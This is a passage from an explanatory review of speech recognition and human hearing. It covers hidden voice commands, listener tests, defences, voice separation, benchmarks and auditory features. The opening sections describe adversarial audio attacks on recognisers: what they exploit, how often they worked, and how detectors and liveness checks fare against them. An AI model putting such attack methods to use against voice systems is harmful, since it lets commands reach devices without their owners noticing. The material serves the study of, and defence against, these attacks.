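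The same team also built a white-box attack on CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser that used an older statistical model instead of a neural network. The attack exploited both the losses in feature extraction and the model's tolerance of speech sounds much shorter than people normally produce. Workers understood only one of 377 hidden commands, compared with 74% of ordinary ones. Three quarters of their answers for the hidden commands contained no correct words.

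In another test, Carlini and colleagues placed a hidden command between two ordinary spoken phrases. Only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it. The researchers conclude that most people did not recognise it as speech, although some may have recognised it and given up.

This attack was much less practical than the black-box one. Sphinx recognised one command in 82 of 100 attempts when it was played from half a metre away with almost no background noise. That command took 32 hours to prepare and was specific to the loudspeaker used to prepare it.

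### Twelve models in 2019

Abdullah and colleagues wanted an attack that did not depend on one model or loudspeaker. They exploited four kinds of information that recognisers discard or tolerate changes in: phase, the order of sound over very short intervals, frequencies above the speech band, and speaking rate. They treated all 12 targets, ten speech recognisers and two speaker-identification systems, as black boxes. Seven of the 12 were proprietary, including services from Google, Microsoft and IBM.

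The study reports 100% success for each of its 12 phrases, which means that the researchers found a working version of each phrase for every model they tried it on. Not every altered recording worked; in one set, about 80% did. For the proprietary models, the researchers found a working version in fewer than ten attempts.

They also played recordings aloud to seven of the recognisers, with the microphone about 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker. The results table lists 35 successes in 39 attempts, including four out of four for one version of Kaldi. According to the text, however, this version failed on all the recordings first chosen for it and recognised only less altered ones. Counting those four as failures would bring the total to 31 of 39.

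These results are good evidence that the attack did not depend on the details of one network. The evidence about recognisers without a hand-designed front end is weaker. The paper says that Mozilla's DeepSpeech uses no predefined signal processing, but it also says that DeepSpeech takes spectrograms as input, and computing a spectrogram is signal processing.

### Could listeners really not understand?

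In their 2019 study, Abdullah and colleagues relied on published psychoacoustics and a comparison of spectrograms instead of testing whether listeners could understand the audio. They objected that the 2016 listening tests had not controlled for listeners' age, first language, hearing, equipment or surroundings. They added that no accepted measure of unintelligibility existed, and that a small study of their own would amount to "merely reporting anecdotes".

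The objections are reasonable, but they are reasons to run a better listening test, because a spectrogram cannot show whether someone will recognise a word. In the 2016 study, workers also transcribed ordinary commands under the same uncontrolled conditions, which provides a useful control. They understood 74% of the ordinary commands and almost none of the white-box ones, a difference that poor headphones cannot easily explain.

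The psychoacoustic argument is right that people cope well with steady added noise, as long as the noise is not too strong, but its claim that they cope badly with discontinuous or erratic sound is too general. In *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022) describe decades of experiments in which people understood speech despite interruptions and other short-range disturbances, even when a substantial part of the signal was missing. In *Data Augmentation with Locally-time Reversed Speech for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Ng and Lee (2021) cite listening studies in which intelligibility stayed above 90% although the fine time order of the speech was wrong.

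Those experiments show that a discontinuous waveform is not enough to make speech unintelligible. However, they did not use the recordings from 2019, and Ng and Lee note that the effect of the finest disturbances on listeners was not well understood. High-pitched sound masks lower-pitched speech poorly, although Abdullah and colleagues also expected sound above the speech band to mask the words. Such sound may still distract or annoy a listener.

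In *Can You Hear Me Now?*, the psychologists Lepori and Firestone (2022) ran the most informative test. They made new recordings with the white-box method of 2016, whose output had seemed the hardest for people to understand. They argued that free transcription is too demanding, because a listener may pick up part of a message without being able to write it down. They recruited 100 people online for each of their five main experiments. All the tasks below except transcription had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

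| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Transcribe the recording after one hearing | 0.6% |
| Choose which of two recordings contains speech | 70.6% |
| Say whether a single recording contains speech | 62.2% |
| Choose the next word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| Answer a spoken sum, such as "six minus two" | 64.6% |

In the first two speech-detection tasks, the recordings without speech were the hidden phrases played backwards, so listeners could not use overall loudness or pitch range to tell which recordings contained speech. With the five original recordings from 2016, listeners chose correctly between forward and backward versions 68.9% of the time.

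The scores are well above chance but low. If listeners either knew the answer to a sum or guessed, a score of 64.6% means they knew it about 29% of the time. Lepori and Firestone had also told them that the recordings contained hidden English. For the next-word task, they used the 20 phrases that earlier listeners had most often classified correctly. A phone owner who hears an unexpected noise has no such help. The results refute the claim that these sounds are meaningless to people, but an attack could still go unnoticed.

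### Knowing the phrase beforehand

Someone who knows what a garbled recording is supposed to say can often hear the words in it. Nextgov's *The Demon Voice That Can Control Your Smartphone* (2017) describes most of the 2016 black-box commands as like a "fearsome demon", and notes that people expecting a hidden command are more likely to make it out. This makes researchers poor judges of their own recordings, so Carlini and colleagues never gave a worker both the ordinary and the hidden version of the same command.

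Multiple-choice answers can also act as hints. A listener who sees "medicine" among the options may think of "laughter is the best medicine" and replay the recording to check. Lepori and Firestone therefore ran a further experiment that showed the options only after the recording had finished. When listeners played it just once, they still chose the right word 69.8% of the time, so such hints cannot explain the result.

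Neither study measured how much knowing the exact phrase improves understanding. The effect would matter in practice, because people give phones a fairly small set of commands. Carlini and colleagues suggest that familiarity may have helped their American workers recognise "Call 911".

### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is for the device to beep, vibrate or light up whenever it accepts a command. This helps only if the owner is present, notices the signal and can still undo the action, and people tend to ignore frequent warnings. Asking the user to confirm each command is safer but slower, and a fixed spoken reply would not work as confirmation, since an attacker could hide that too. Carlini and colleagues considered asking users to solve an audio puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. But Google's recogniser perfectly transcribed more than half of the puzzles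 from one popular service and more than two thirds from another.

Slightly degrading all incoming sound helps block hidden commands, because they are already close to the limit of what the machine can recognise. In tests on thousands of recordings, a mild version reduced the share of hidden sentences transcribed correctly from 41.7% to 26.6%, while accuracy on ordinary speech fell by about 1%. A stronger version reduced the share to 7.5%, but accuracy on ordinary speech fell by about 14%.

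A trained detector did better, catching 99.8% of the black-box commands and wrongly rejecting 0.2% of ordinary ones. But it caught only 69% of the white-box commands, which were absent from its training data, and it rejected 0.8% of recordings from a separate collection of accented speech. Someone who gives 20 commands a day would have one wrongly rejected about every 25 days at the lower error rate, or every 6 days at the higher. The researchers did not test the detector against attackers who were trying to evade it.

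Many recognisers check whether a recording contains speech before transcribing it. Abdullah and colleagues ran a standard check on 36 of their altered recordings, and it detected speech in all of them. A stricter check can remove real speech. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a version of Whisper behind a speech-presence check had a word error rate of 1.0% on normal speech and 42.9% on whispered speech. Two other Whisper set-ups in the same comparison had rates of 11.5% and 2.1% on whispered speech.

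Checking who is speaking also has limits. In the 2019 study, both speaker-identification services attributed every altered recording to its original speaker. An attacker would need a recording of the right person, so the check still stops commands in other voices. But owners have to train it, and it is awkward on a device that a family shares.

A liveness check tests whether the sound comes from a living person or a loudspeaker. One proposed method looks for very low frequencies that loudspeakers produce and most voices do not. Abdullah and colleagues expected such checks to work fairly well against their attack, but to raise some false alarms. The checks could also shut out people who speak through a speech synthesiser.

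### Do newer recognisers have the same weakness?

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat these experiments on Whisper or another recogniser trained on far more data. The success rates from 2015 to 2019 were measured on older systems, and the white-box results come from a type of recogniser that neural networks have largely replaced.

Whisper and many of its successors still use log-mel features without phase, so different sounds can still produce the same features. But a full set of mel bands preserves more spectral detail than the few cepstral coefficients common in older systems, so a sound can be altered less without changing its features. A network trained on more data might learn to transcribe badly distorted speech and therefore accept more hidden commands, but it might also reject sounds that do not resemble any real recording.

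*Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) altered the timing of sentences containing easily confused words. One change helped second-language listeners but barely helped Whisper. Slowing the speech throughout helped Whisper most, reducing its error rate on those words from 21.4% to 16.4%. Whisper therefore does not use the duration of sounds as those listeners do, but the experiment does not show whether it would respond to a command that people cannot understand.

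*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that Whisper also often writes a sentence when a recording contains no speech. This error happens without an attacker, but an attacker would find it much harder to make Whisper produce a particular command from such a recording.

People can also understand some speech that machines cannot transcribe. Adolfi and colleagues found that neural recognisers resembled human listeners under several kinds of disturbance, but all of them failed under one condition in which people recover the words. Ng and Lee's recognisers made more errors when the fine time order of speech was disturbed. Adding disturbed speech to the training data improved recognition of ordinary speech, and in one Mandarin test the share of wrong characters fell from 7.4% to 6.3%. Ng and Lee did not report whether the retrained recognisers also became better at recognising disturbed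 speech.

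## Following one voice among several

People can usually follow one conversation in a crowded room, even though competing voices mask parts of it. The listener also has to work out which of the audible sounds belong to which talker. Cherry (1953), in *Some Experiments on the Recognition of Speech*, called this task the "cocktail party problem" and asked how people solve it and how an engineer could build a machine to do the same.

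### Cherry's experiments

Cherry suggested five things that might help a listener follow one voice among several: the voices come from different directions, the talkers' lips and gestures are visible, the voices differ in pitch and speed, the accents differ, and some sequences of words are more likely than others. To remove all but the last, Cherry recorded one person reading two passages and mixed the recordings on one tape. A listener then had to repeat one passage aloud, without taking notes, but could replay the tape as often as they liked.

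The listener found this very hard and played some phrases 10 to 20 times, but separated the passages almost completely. No mistake was longer than two or three words, and phrases taken from the wrong passage tended to fit the sentence. Cherry then strung together 150 clichés from newspaper reports of speeches. A listener can predict the rest of a cliché from its first words, but not which cliché comes next. The listener now recognised whole clichés but took about as many from one speech as from the other, so much of the separation in the first test had depended on prediction.

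The task became easy when Cherry played one message to each ear through headphones. Listeners could repeat either message as they heard it, though in a monotone and sometimes with little idea of what it was about. Afterwards they could say almost nothing about the message in the other ear.

| Sound in the ignored ear | What listeners reported |
|---|---|
| A man speaking English | Speech, but no words and no definite language |
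| A woman speaking English | Nearly always a change of voice |
| A man's speech played backwards | "Something queer" for a few, normal speech for others |
| A steady 400 Hz tone | Always noticed |

Because the questions came afterwards, listeners might have recognised words and forgotten them. Another of Cherry's tests suggests that listeners do recognise some words in the ignored ear. He played the same message to both ears, with a long delay between them that he gradually shortened. Nearly all the listeners eventually noticed that the ignored ear was getting the same words.

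Teoh, Ahmed and Lalor measured the difference more precisely in *Attention Differentially Affects Acoustic and Phonetic Feature Encoding in a Multispeaker Environment* (2022). Fourteen people heard one Sherlock Holmes story from the left and another from the right. On four-option questions, they scored 73.2% for the story they attended to and 27.2% for the other, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Electrical recordings from the scalp reflected the acoustics of both stories, but showed sounds being sorted into phonetic classes only for the attended story.

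### The cues that hold a voice together

Auditory scene analysis is the psychologist Albert Bregman's term for recovering separate sounds from a mixture. In his account, the brain groups sound into streams, each meant to correspond to one source. *Auditory Scene Analysis* (Bregman, 2008) divides this task into simultaneous grouping, which combines the frequencies that belong together at one moment, and sequential grouping, which connects sounds over time.

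Pitch helps with the first task because the components of a voiced sound are multiples of one fundamental frequency. If one talker's fundamental is 120 Hz and another's is 200 Hz, components at 240, 360 and 480 Hz fit the first voice, and components at 400 and 800 Hz fit the second. A component at 600 Hz fits both, so pitch alone cannot identify its source. Timing may help, since components that start and stop together usually come from one source. When a sound suddenly becomes stronger and more complex, the brain can also treat the earlier sound as continuing and assign the rest to a new source, which Bregman calls the old-plus-new heuristic.

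Sequential grouping relies on similarity, because most sources change slowly. A sound that closely resembles the one just before it in pitch, spectrum, level and direction probably has the same source. Each of these rules can fail. A yodeller's pitch jumps, echoes blur the starts of sounds, and voices from around a corner may share a direction. Bregman therefore compares the process to a vote among cues. People also use what they have learned. Bregman's example is hearing one's own name in a crowded room.

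Bronkhorst (2015) reviews how much the various cues help in *The cocktail-party problem revisited*. In one common test, two people of the same sex speak at once, each naming a colour and a number, and the listener reports the pair that follows a given call sign. When both voices were at the same level, listeners got about 60% right, and almost all their errors were words from the other talker. They had heard the words but attached them to the wrong voice, which is a failure of sequential grouping. When the competing voice was stronger, scores were about 20 percentage points higher for talkers of different sexes than for talkers of the same sex. Differences in pitch and vocal tract length both contribute to this advantage, and their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects.

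A voice is easier to follow when it comes from a different direction than competing sounds. The head weakens sound reaching the far ear by up to 20 dB at high frequencies, so one ear often receives a better signal-to-noise ratio. The brain can also compare the two ears' signals to suppress some of the interference. The difference in direction helps with grouping too. Freyman and colleagues, whose work Bronkhorst describes, played a competing sound from the front and, a few milliseconds earlier, from the right. Because of the precedence effect, listeners heard it on the right. This illusion gave an advantage of about 8 dB when the competing sound was speech, but only 1 dB when it was noise.

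Context can then fill gaps. By Bronkhorst's estimate, people can supply 70 to 90% of the words missing from short everyday sentences.

### Energetic and informational masking

Researchers call ordinary masking energetic because the competing sound overwhelms the wanted one in the same frequency range at the same time. Informational masking is the remaining interference, such as confusion over which voice is which. Kidd, Mason and colleagues (2016) set out to measure the two separately in *Determining the energetic and informational components of speech-on-speech masking*.

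Six young adults with normal hearing listened for a woman whose five-word sentence began with the name "Sue". Two or four other people spoke similar sentences at the same time. The table gives the level of the target voice, relative to each competing voice, at which listeners identified half of the words.

| Competing voices | Two competitors | Four competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Women, from the same direction | −0.4 dB | 3.3 dB |
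| Men, from the same direction | −21.8 dB | −10.7 dB |
| Women, with each word reversed | −17.1 dB | −4.5 dB |
| Women, from other directions | −19.6 dB | −9.1 dB |

When the two competing talkers were men instead of women, listeners could follow a target about 21 dB weaker. To find out whether the men masked less of the target's energy, Kidd and colleagues divided the sound into 128 frequency channels and 20-millisecond windows, and kept only the pieces in which the target was at least as strong as the competitors combined. With two competitors of any type, the thresholds for this reduced sound were between −28.7 and −30.6 dB, so about the same amount of target speech was available in all four conditions. In the hardest condition, the thresholds for the reduced and full sound differed by 30 dB, mostly because of informational masking.

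The voices in the experiment drew on the same short word list to make confusion likely, so 30 dB is not typical of a party. Some energetic masking also spreads between neighbouring pieces of sound, which raised thresholds by 3 to 5 dB in an earlier test with noise. Reversed speech has no words to confuse with the target's, but it still raised the threshold 12.5 dB above its level for the reduced sound. *Noises on*, a review of how the brain handles noise, points out that reversal also changes the waveform, turning the sharp attacks and slow decays of natural speech into slow attacks and sharp decays.

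When more people talk at once, there are fewer gaps in which to hear one voice, and differences in the voices' directions help less. According to *Hearing in categories aids speech streaming at the “cocktail party”*, earlier experiments found a benefit from spatial separation only with fewer than about six sources.

### A network that listens for a cued voice

When an animal or a person attends to a sound, nerve cells tuned to the sound's features respond more strongly, as if their activity had been multiplied. In *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures of human selective listening* (2026), Griffith, Hess and McDermott tested whether such multiplication could be enough to pick out a voice.

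Their neural network first receives a two-second recording of one talker, the cue, and then a two-second mixture in which the same talker says something else. It has to pick the middle word of that talker's speech from a list of 800. The front end imitates the ear more closely than a log-mel spectrogram does. It has 40 gammatone filters for each ear, raises their output to the power of 0.3 and keeps 10,000 values per second in each band, compared with 100 in a standard recogniser. The higher rate preserves the tiny differences in timing between the ears.

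At every stage, the network averages its response to the cue over time. It converts the average m for each feature into a gain g:

g = θ₁ + (1 − θ₁) / (1 + e^(−θ₂(m − θ₃)))

Training sets the three constants, which determine the lowest gain, the steepness of the curve and its midpoint. If they were 0.1, 10 and 0.5, a feature with an average of 0.9 in the cue would get a gain of 0.98, and one with an average of 0.1 would get 0.12. The network multiplies its response to the mixture by these gains. If the cue voice is low-pitched, for example, features of low-pitched voices stay almost unchanged, while those of high-pitched voices shrink. The next stage normalises the result, which restores its overall strength.

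Griffith and colleagues trained ten networks of different designs on nearly four million examples and averaged their results. They never trained the networks to copy people's answers. In the main listening experiment, 195 people did the same task online, choosing from the same 800 words. People and networks both did better when the competing talker was of the other sex or spoke Mandarin instead of English. Both also reported the wrong talker's words more often when that talker was louder or of the same sex as the target, although people made this mistake slightly more often than the networks. Some of these errors may therefore be unavoidable when two voices share many features.

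A separate comparison, using data from 47 other listeners, found a correlation of 0.98 between the scores of people and networks across 43 kinds of background noise. This is weaker evidence about attention than it seems, because each recording had only one voice, and earlier networks without a cue had already matched people's performance in noise.

The networks' predictions are better evidence. Griffith and colleagues ran the networks on every combination of positions for two talkers, far more than they could test on people. Separating the voices horizontally helped much more than separating them vertically, and a talker straight ahead needed less separation from a competitor than a talker off to one side. Experiments with 33 and 28 people in a room full of loudspeakers confirmed both patterns.

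Networks without explicit gains behaved moderately less like people. The full design accounted for 96% of the variation in human scores across conditions, a version with gains only at the first stage for 92%, and a plain network that received the cue as extra input for 86%. Griffith and colleagues accept that a larger plain network with more training data might do as well. The study supports the claim that multiplicative gains are enough to reproduce much of people's behaviour when they have just heard the target voice alone. MIT News' *How the brain handles the "cocktail party problem"* makes a broader claim, that the study shows these gains are enough to explain how the brain solves the problem. But people can also listen for a voice they remember, or towards a place someone has pointed out, and the networks cannot.

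### Time-frequency masks

Early programs for separating voices copied Bregman's rules directly. They grouped components that shared a fundamental frequency or started at the same time, then kept the parts of the spectrogram that belonged to one group. This approach is called computational auditory scene analysis.

The selection takes the form of a mask, a grid of numbers that multiply the cells of the spectrogram. Suppose that in one cell the target voice has a level of 50 dB and an interfering voice 40 dB. The target has ten times the power, so

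ratio mask = target power / (target power + interferer power) = 10 / (10 + 1) ≈ 0.91

A binary mask makes an all-or-nothing choice and gives this cell a 1. If the levels were the other way round, the ratio mask would be 0.09 and the binary mask 0. (These masks have nothing to do with masking thresholds, despite the name.)

Masks work because speech concentrates its energy in a small part of the spectrogram at any moment, so one voice usually dominates each cell. In the example, the two voices together have a level of 50.4 dB, almost the same as the target alone. Bronkhorst notes that the ear's compression has a similar effect, in which the "winner takes all". Kidd and colleagues made their reduced sound with an ideal binary mask, and it shows how much a perfect mask could help human listeners.

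Computing an ideal mask requires separate recordings of the voices, which are not available in practice. Modern systems therefore train a neural network to estimate the mask, or the separated waveforms, from the mixture. The training examples are artificial mixtures for which the correct answer is known. The mask still depends on which sound is stronger, much as the ear does, but the network learns its own grouping rules, so developers don't have to write rules about harmonics or onsets.

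### Matching outputs to talkers

A network that separates two voices has two outputs, and during training the software has to compare each output with the correct voice. But nothing in the sound determines which voice should go in which output. If the training data list Anna first and Ben second, the network could separate them perfectly and still receive a large penalty for putting Ben in the first output.

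Permutation-invariant training, which Dong Yu and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries every assignment and uses the one with the smallest total error. Suppose the errors are as follows:

| | Compared with Anna | Compared with Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 2 | 4 |

Matching output 1 to Anna and output 2 to Ben gives a total error of 5 + 4 = 9. Swapping them gives 1 + 2 = 3, so training uses the swapped assignment. There are two possible assignments for two talkers, six for three and 24 for four.

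If the software chose a new assignment for each frame, the network could swap the voices halfway through a sentence without a penalty. Later versions therefore choose one assignment for the whole recording, which forces the network to keep each voice in one output throughout. The result is equivalent to sequential grouping in human hearing, though the method only matches outputs to voices and does not copy any process in the ear.

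### Target talkers, microphone arrays and overlapping transcripts

A voice assistant usually needs to recognize only its owner's words. In target-speaker extraction, a network uses a short sample of the wanted voice to recover that voice from a mixture. Target-speaker recognition outputs the text directly. Both resemble Griffith and colleagues' task with a cue, and they avoid the assignment problem because they produce only one output.

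Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in Cocktail Party*, built such a recogniser on a small language model. The input is three seconds of the target voice, three seconds of silence and then the mixture. They trained the model to reason in writing before it transcribes, noting how many people are speaking, their sex, when each one speaks, and how similar each voice is to the sample on a scale of 1 to 5. On mixtures of audiobook recordings, this step lowered the word error rate from 7.4% to 5.29% for two talkers and from 17.24% to 13.57% for three. Further training on difficult examples lowered the rates to 4.84% and 12.23%. The written reasoning uses some of the same cues as a listener, but the similarity scores in the training data came from another network, not from measurements of hearing.

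Microphone arrays use direction to pick out a voice. If two microphones are 10 centimetres apart, sound from one side reaches the second about 0.29 milliseconds after the first, or nearly five samples at 16,000 samples per second. Delaying the first signal by that amount aligns the voice in both signals. Adding them then doubles the voice's amplitude, which quadruples its power, but only doubles the power of noise that is uncorrelated between the microphones. This improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 3 dB. With seven microphones, the ideal improvement is 8.5 dB.

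An array can also cancel a voice from one direction by subtracting the aligned signals. A standard model of human hearing works in much the same way, equalising the level and timing of the interfering sound at the two ears and then subtracting one ear's signal from the other's. Arrays rely on the same physical differences as a pair of ears, but they can have more than two microphones. This processing has to come before the log-mel stage, which discards phase and with it most of the timing information.

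Some recognisers transcribe overlapping speech without separating the sound. In serialised output training, the network learns to write the words of whoever began first, then a marker for a change of talker, then the words of the next person. Zhang, Su and colleagues note that the method doesn't link the transcripts to particular people, so it suits meeting records better than a personal assistant. Transcribing every talker in this way is quite different from what a person does when repeating one message and ignoring another.

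### Questions about two stories at once

People have difficulty attending to two voices at once, but a machine may not. In *Benchmarking Humans and Machines on Complex Multilingual Speech Understanding Tasks*, Kankanala, Chandra and Ganapathy (2025) mixed pairs of three-minute stories at equal strength, one read by a man and the other by a woman. They told 40 listeners and several audio language models to focus on one story, then asked multiple-choice questions with four options about both. Half of the listeners were native Hindi speakers and half were native Kannada speakers, and all spoke English as a second language.

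The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for the attended voice and then for the ignored one.

| | English | Hindi | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72.5 / 60.4 | 91.0 / 59.0 | 80.8 / 45.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8 / 82.3 | 97.0 / 82.5 | 88.5 / 82.0 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 85.8 / 84.8 | 83.5 / 82.0 | 73.0 / 70.5 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 71.5 / 73.5 | 34.5 / 31.5 | 22.0 / 20.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than people on the ignored voice in every language. Its scores for the two voices differed by 5.5 to 14.5 points, while people's differed by 12 to 36 and GPT-4o's by at most 2.5. On the attended voice, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to outscore people in their native languages. Audio Flamingo 3, a much smaller open model, scored close to chance in Kannada.

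Kankanala and colleagues describe the models as both unselective and superhuman. Both descriptions fit, because the instruction was to focus on one voice but correct answers about either voice earned credit. The test also required more memory from people, who answered up to 20 questions after three minutes of listening, while a model received the recording and the questions together.

Kankanala and colleagues' listeners scored surprisingly high on the ignored story compared with the 27.2% that Teoh and colleagues found. In that earlier figure's experiment, the voices came from opposite sides, which makes one easier to ignore, and the ignored story was played in one-minute pieces in random order. Kankanala and colleagues' listeners heard both voices in both ears. They had also practised with questions on both stories, so they may have tried to follow both. Some answers may also have been guessable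 without the audio, but the study does not report testing this.

### A room with four conversations

Machines look much less capable in the ninth CHiME challenge, one of a series of competitions in recognising speech under difficult conditions. *A Cocktail-Party Benchmark* (Nguyen, Zmolikova and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings of up to eight people around a table, in up to four conversations at once. A camera in the middle films everyone and records the sound from 50 centimetres to 2 metres away. The system has to transcribe each person separately and work out who is talking with whom.

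Recognisers that used only sound had word error rates above 100%. Adding video of the talkers' faces, one of the cues on Cherry's list, cut the rate to 55.36% for the best ready-made system. Further training on the challenge's own recordings lowered it to 49.90% for a system of the same design. Most of the remaining errors were inserted words.

To find the conversations, the baseline system measures how long each pair of people talk at the same time. The less they overlap, the more likely they are to be talking to each other, because people in a conversation usually take turns. This rule scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

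Differences in scoring explain much of the contrast with Gemini's results. The CHiME score counts every word credited to the wrong person as an error, while Kankanala and colleagues' test gives credit for picking up everything that is said. Suppose four people each say 100 words, and a system recognizes every word correctly but cannot tell the voices apart. If it gives the full transcript for each person, each transcript has 300 inserted words and an error rate of 300%. The same system could still answer questions about any of the four speakers.

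The recordings differ just as much. Kankanala and colleagues used clear recordings of a man and a woman reading continuous stories, which give plenty of context, and a listener can miss many words and still choose the right answer. The CHiME recordings contain distant, casual and fragmentary talk, with echoes and often several voices of the same sex. The systems also differ, as Nguyen and colleagues did not report results for Gemini or GPT-4o. They also did not test how well people do with the central recording alone. The annotators who wrote the correct transcripts had a separate microphone and video for each talker, so the benchmark cannot be used to measure how far machines are behind people.

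### Overlapping speech in 2026

General-purpose recognisers still fail when voices overlap heavily. *Xiaomi-CocktailASR-1 Technical Report* (2026) gives word error rates between 60% and 160% for such systems, including Qwen3-ASR and StepAudio2, on heavily overlapping artificial mixtures, and attributes the errors to their inability to handle more than one talker. Xiaomi's own target-speaker model, trained on large numbers of mixtures, has error rates from 2.90% to 12.29% in the report's evaluation. Specialised training evidently matters more here than general transcription skill, since the systems that failed are among the best on single voices.

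Qwen3-ASR did better on real recordings than on the artificial ones, partly because real conversations contain stretches in which only one person speaks. *Who Spoke What When?* (2026), which evaluates language models on conversations, puts the overlap in three common test sets at about 14% for two-person interviews, 25% for dinner parties and 29% for office meetings. A low error rate on a meeting may therefore be weak evidence of how well a recogniser handles two people speaking at once.

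Several conversations in one room are harder to process even when the correct words are known. *Audio-Visual Turn-taking Prediction in Cocktail Party Scenarios* (2026) reports an attempt to find the exact time of each word in such recordings by matching known transcripts to the sound, but the speech overlapped too much for the software to do this reliably.

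## Auditory features compared with learned ones

Engineers can try to improve on the log-mel spectrogram by copying the ear more closely or by letting a network learn its own features from recordings.

The argument for closer imitation is that a hearing model supplies knowledge that a network would otherwise have to learn from its training data. Shah and Raj point out that training on varied recordings protects a recogniser against the kinds of noise in those recordings, but much less against unfamiliar noise and hardly at all against adversarial examples. The argument for learning is that a hand-designed feature may discard useful information that no later layer can recover. If ear-like filters help, a network trained on enough speech should learn them anyway.

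### Nine kinds of features in one recogniser

Shah and Raj trained the same recogniser on nine sets of features, using LibriSpeech (960 hours of English audiobooks). The recogniser was a 13-million-parameter Conformer, a network that combines convolution with attention. Every filter bank had 80 bands, so the rest of the network could stay the same. Two of the nine sets had no filter bank and needed a larger input layer, because a plain spectrogram has about five times as many values per frame.

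The table shows the word error rate on clean speech, without a language model, and how many percentage points it rose on distorted speech. The distorted recordings came from Speech Robust Bench, a test collection with more than 100 kinds of noise and other disturbance.

| Features | Clean speech | Rise on distorted speech |
|---|---|---|
| Gammatone | 4.65% | 20.0 points |
| Log spectrogram without bands | 4.66% | 21.9 points |
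| Gammatone with masking | 5.02% | 22.2 points |
| Log-mel | 5.25% | 23.7 points |
| Difference of gammatones | 5.27% | 21.0 points |
| Power-normalised | 5.69% | 22.8 points |
| Masked spectrogram without bands | 5.71% | 26.8 points |
| Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients | 8.31% | 33.8 points |
| Power-normalised cepstral coefficients | 8.35% | 31.0 points |

Gammatone features produced 11% fewer errors on clean speech than log-mel features. The log spectrogram, which has evenly spaced frequencies and no auditory filters, came within 0.01 points of the gammatone result, a difference of about five words in a test set of about 52,600. The improvement over log-mel features therefore doesn't show that imitating hearing more closely helps. Shah and Raj conclude that gammatone filters keep most of the relevant information in the full spectrogram. The mel filters evidently lost some of it, at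 least for a network this small.

Masking is easier to judge, because the two gammatone rows differ only in whether the front end sets masked components to zero. Setting them to zero raised the error rate on clean speech and made distorted speech harder to recognise. This fits the evidence from *Dompteur* that recognisers use sounds people cannot hear. The cosine transform did more harm than masking, adding 3.1 points to the error rate of the mel features and 2.7 points to that of the power-normalised ones.

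### Lateral suppression

The difference-of-gammatones feature imitates lateral suppression, in which the ear's response to one frequency weakens when neighbouring frequencies are present. This can happen even if the neighbouring sound is too faint to hear. Some older models of the cochlea include the effect, but they run too slowly for a modern recogniser. Shah and Raj built suppression into the filter bank instead, so their feature takes no more computation than a log-mel spectrogram.

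Each filter starts as an ordinary gammatone filter whose weights add up to 1. The software subtracts a broader filter with the same centre, whose weights also add up to 1, and rescales the result so that its positive weights add up to 1. A simplified example with five frequencies shows the effect:

| | Far below | Below | Centre | Above | Far above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
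| Broad filter | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Difference, rescaled | −0.5 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.125 | −0.5 |

A sound of strength 8 at the centre frequency gives an output of 6. Adding a sound of strength 4 at each of the two outer frequencies lowers the output to 6 − 2 − 2 = 2. If all five frequencies are equally strong, the output is zero. The filter therefore responds mainly to peaks in the spectrum and very little to a flat hiss. A cube root, which unlike a logarithm can handle negative numbers, then compresses the output.

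Shah and Raj tested the features against the masking-limited attack of Qin and colleagues. They tried it on only ten recordings because it takes so much computation. The error rate in the table measures how much the recogniser's transcript differs from the attacker's sentence, so a low rate means the attack worked.

| Features | Signal-to-noise ratio | Errors in the attacker's sentence |
|---|---|---|
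| Log-mel | 21.3 dB | 6.6% |
| Gammatone | 15.2 dB | 13.2% |
| Log spectrogram without bands | 15.0 dB | 3.7% |
| Power-normalised | 13.4 dB | 8.1% |
| Masked spectrogram without bands | 10.8 dB | 19.1% |
| Gammatone with masking | 10.1 dB | 7.4% |
| Difference of gammatones | 8.6 dB | 0% |

Despite lateral suppression, the attack got every word of the attacker's sentences into the transcripts, but it needed 12.7 dB more noise than against log-mel features, or about 19 times the energy. Shah and Raj expect listeners to notice noise this strong. They are probably right, though they relied on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is an imperfect guide to audibility when a masking model shapes the noise.

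About half of the 12.7 dB may be unrelated to hearing, since the plain log spectrogram already forced the attacker to add 6.3 dB. In a separate test with attacks that aimed only to cause errors, the log spectrogram also came second to the difference of gammatones, and log-mel features did worst.

The samples are very small. All the error rates in the table are multiples of 1/136, so the ten target sentences apparently had 136 words in total, and 6.6% is nine words. The 19.1% for the masked spectrogram may also be misleading. An attacker of this kind improves the added sound in small steps, calculating how each change would affect the transcript. A front end that abruptly sets values to zero can disrupt this calculation without making the recogniser more robust, and Shah and Raj suspect that this happened here. An attacker with a different method might do better.

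### Where log-mel features did better

Shah and Raj also trained a Branchformer, a related design with 104 million parameters. On clean audiobooks without a language model, gammatone features still had a lower error rate than log-mel features, 3.11% against 3.66%. With a language model and a wider search among candidate transcripts, log-mel features had the lowest rate at 2.01%, compared with 2.07% for gammatone features and 2.11% for the difference of gammatones. The gap was wider on a harder set of audiobook recordings, where the rates were 4.78%, 5.25% and 5.21% respectively.

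Log-mel features also gave lower error rates than the difference of gammatones on other kinds of speech. The rates were 7.52% compared with 8.21% for recorded TED talks, and 6.11% compared with 6.19% for Spanish audiobooks.

The larger model also did not need ear-like features to handle distorted speech. The table shows the rise in word error rate in percentage points.

| Training data | Log-mel | Gammatone | Difference of gammatones |
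|---|---|---|---|
| English audiobooks | 16.5 | 17.4 | 16.9 |
| TED talks | 28.9 | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Spanish audiobooks | 25.6 | not reported | 28.4 |

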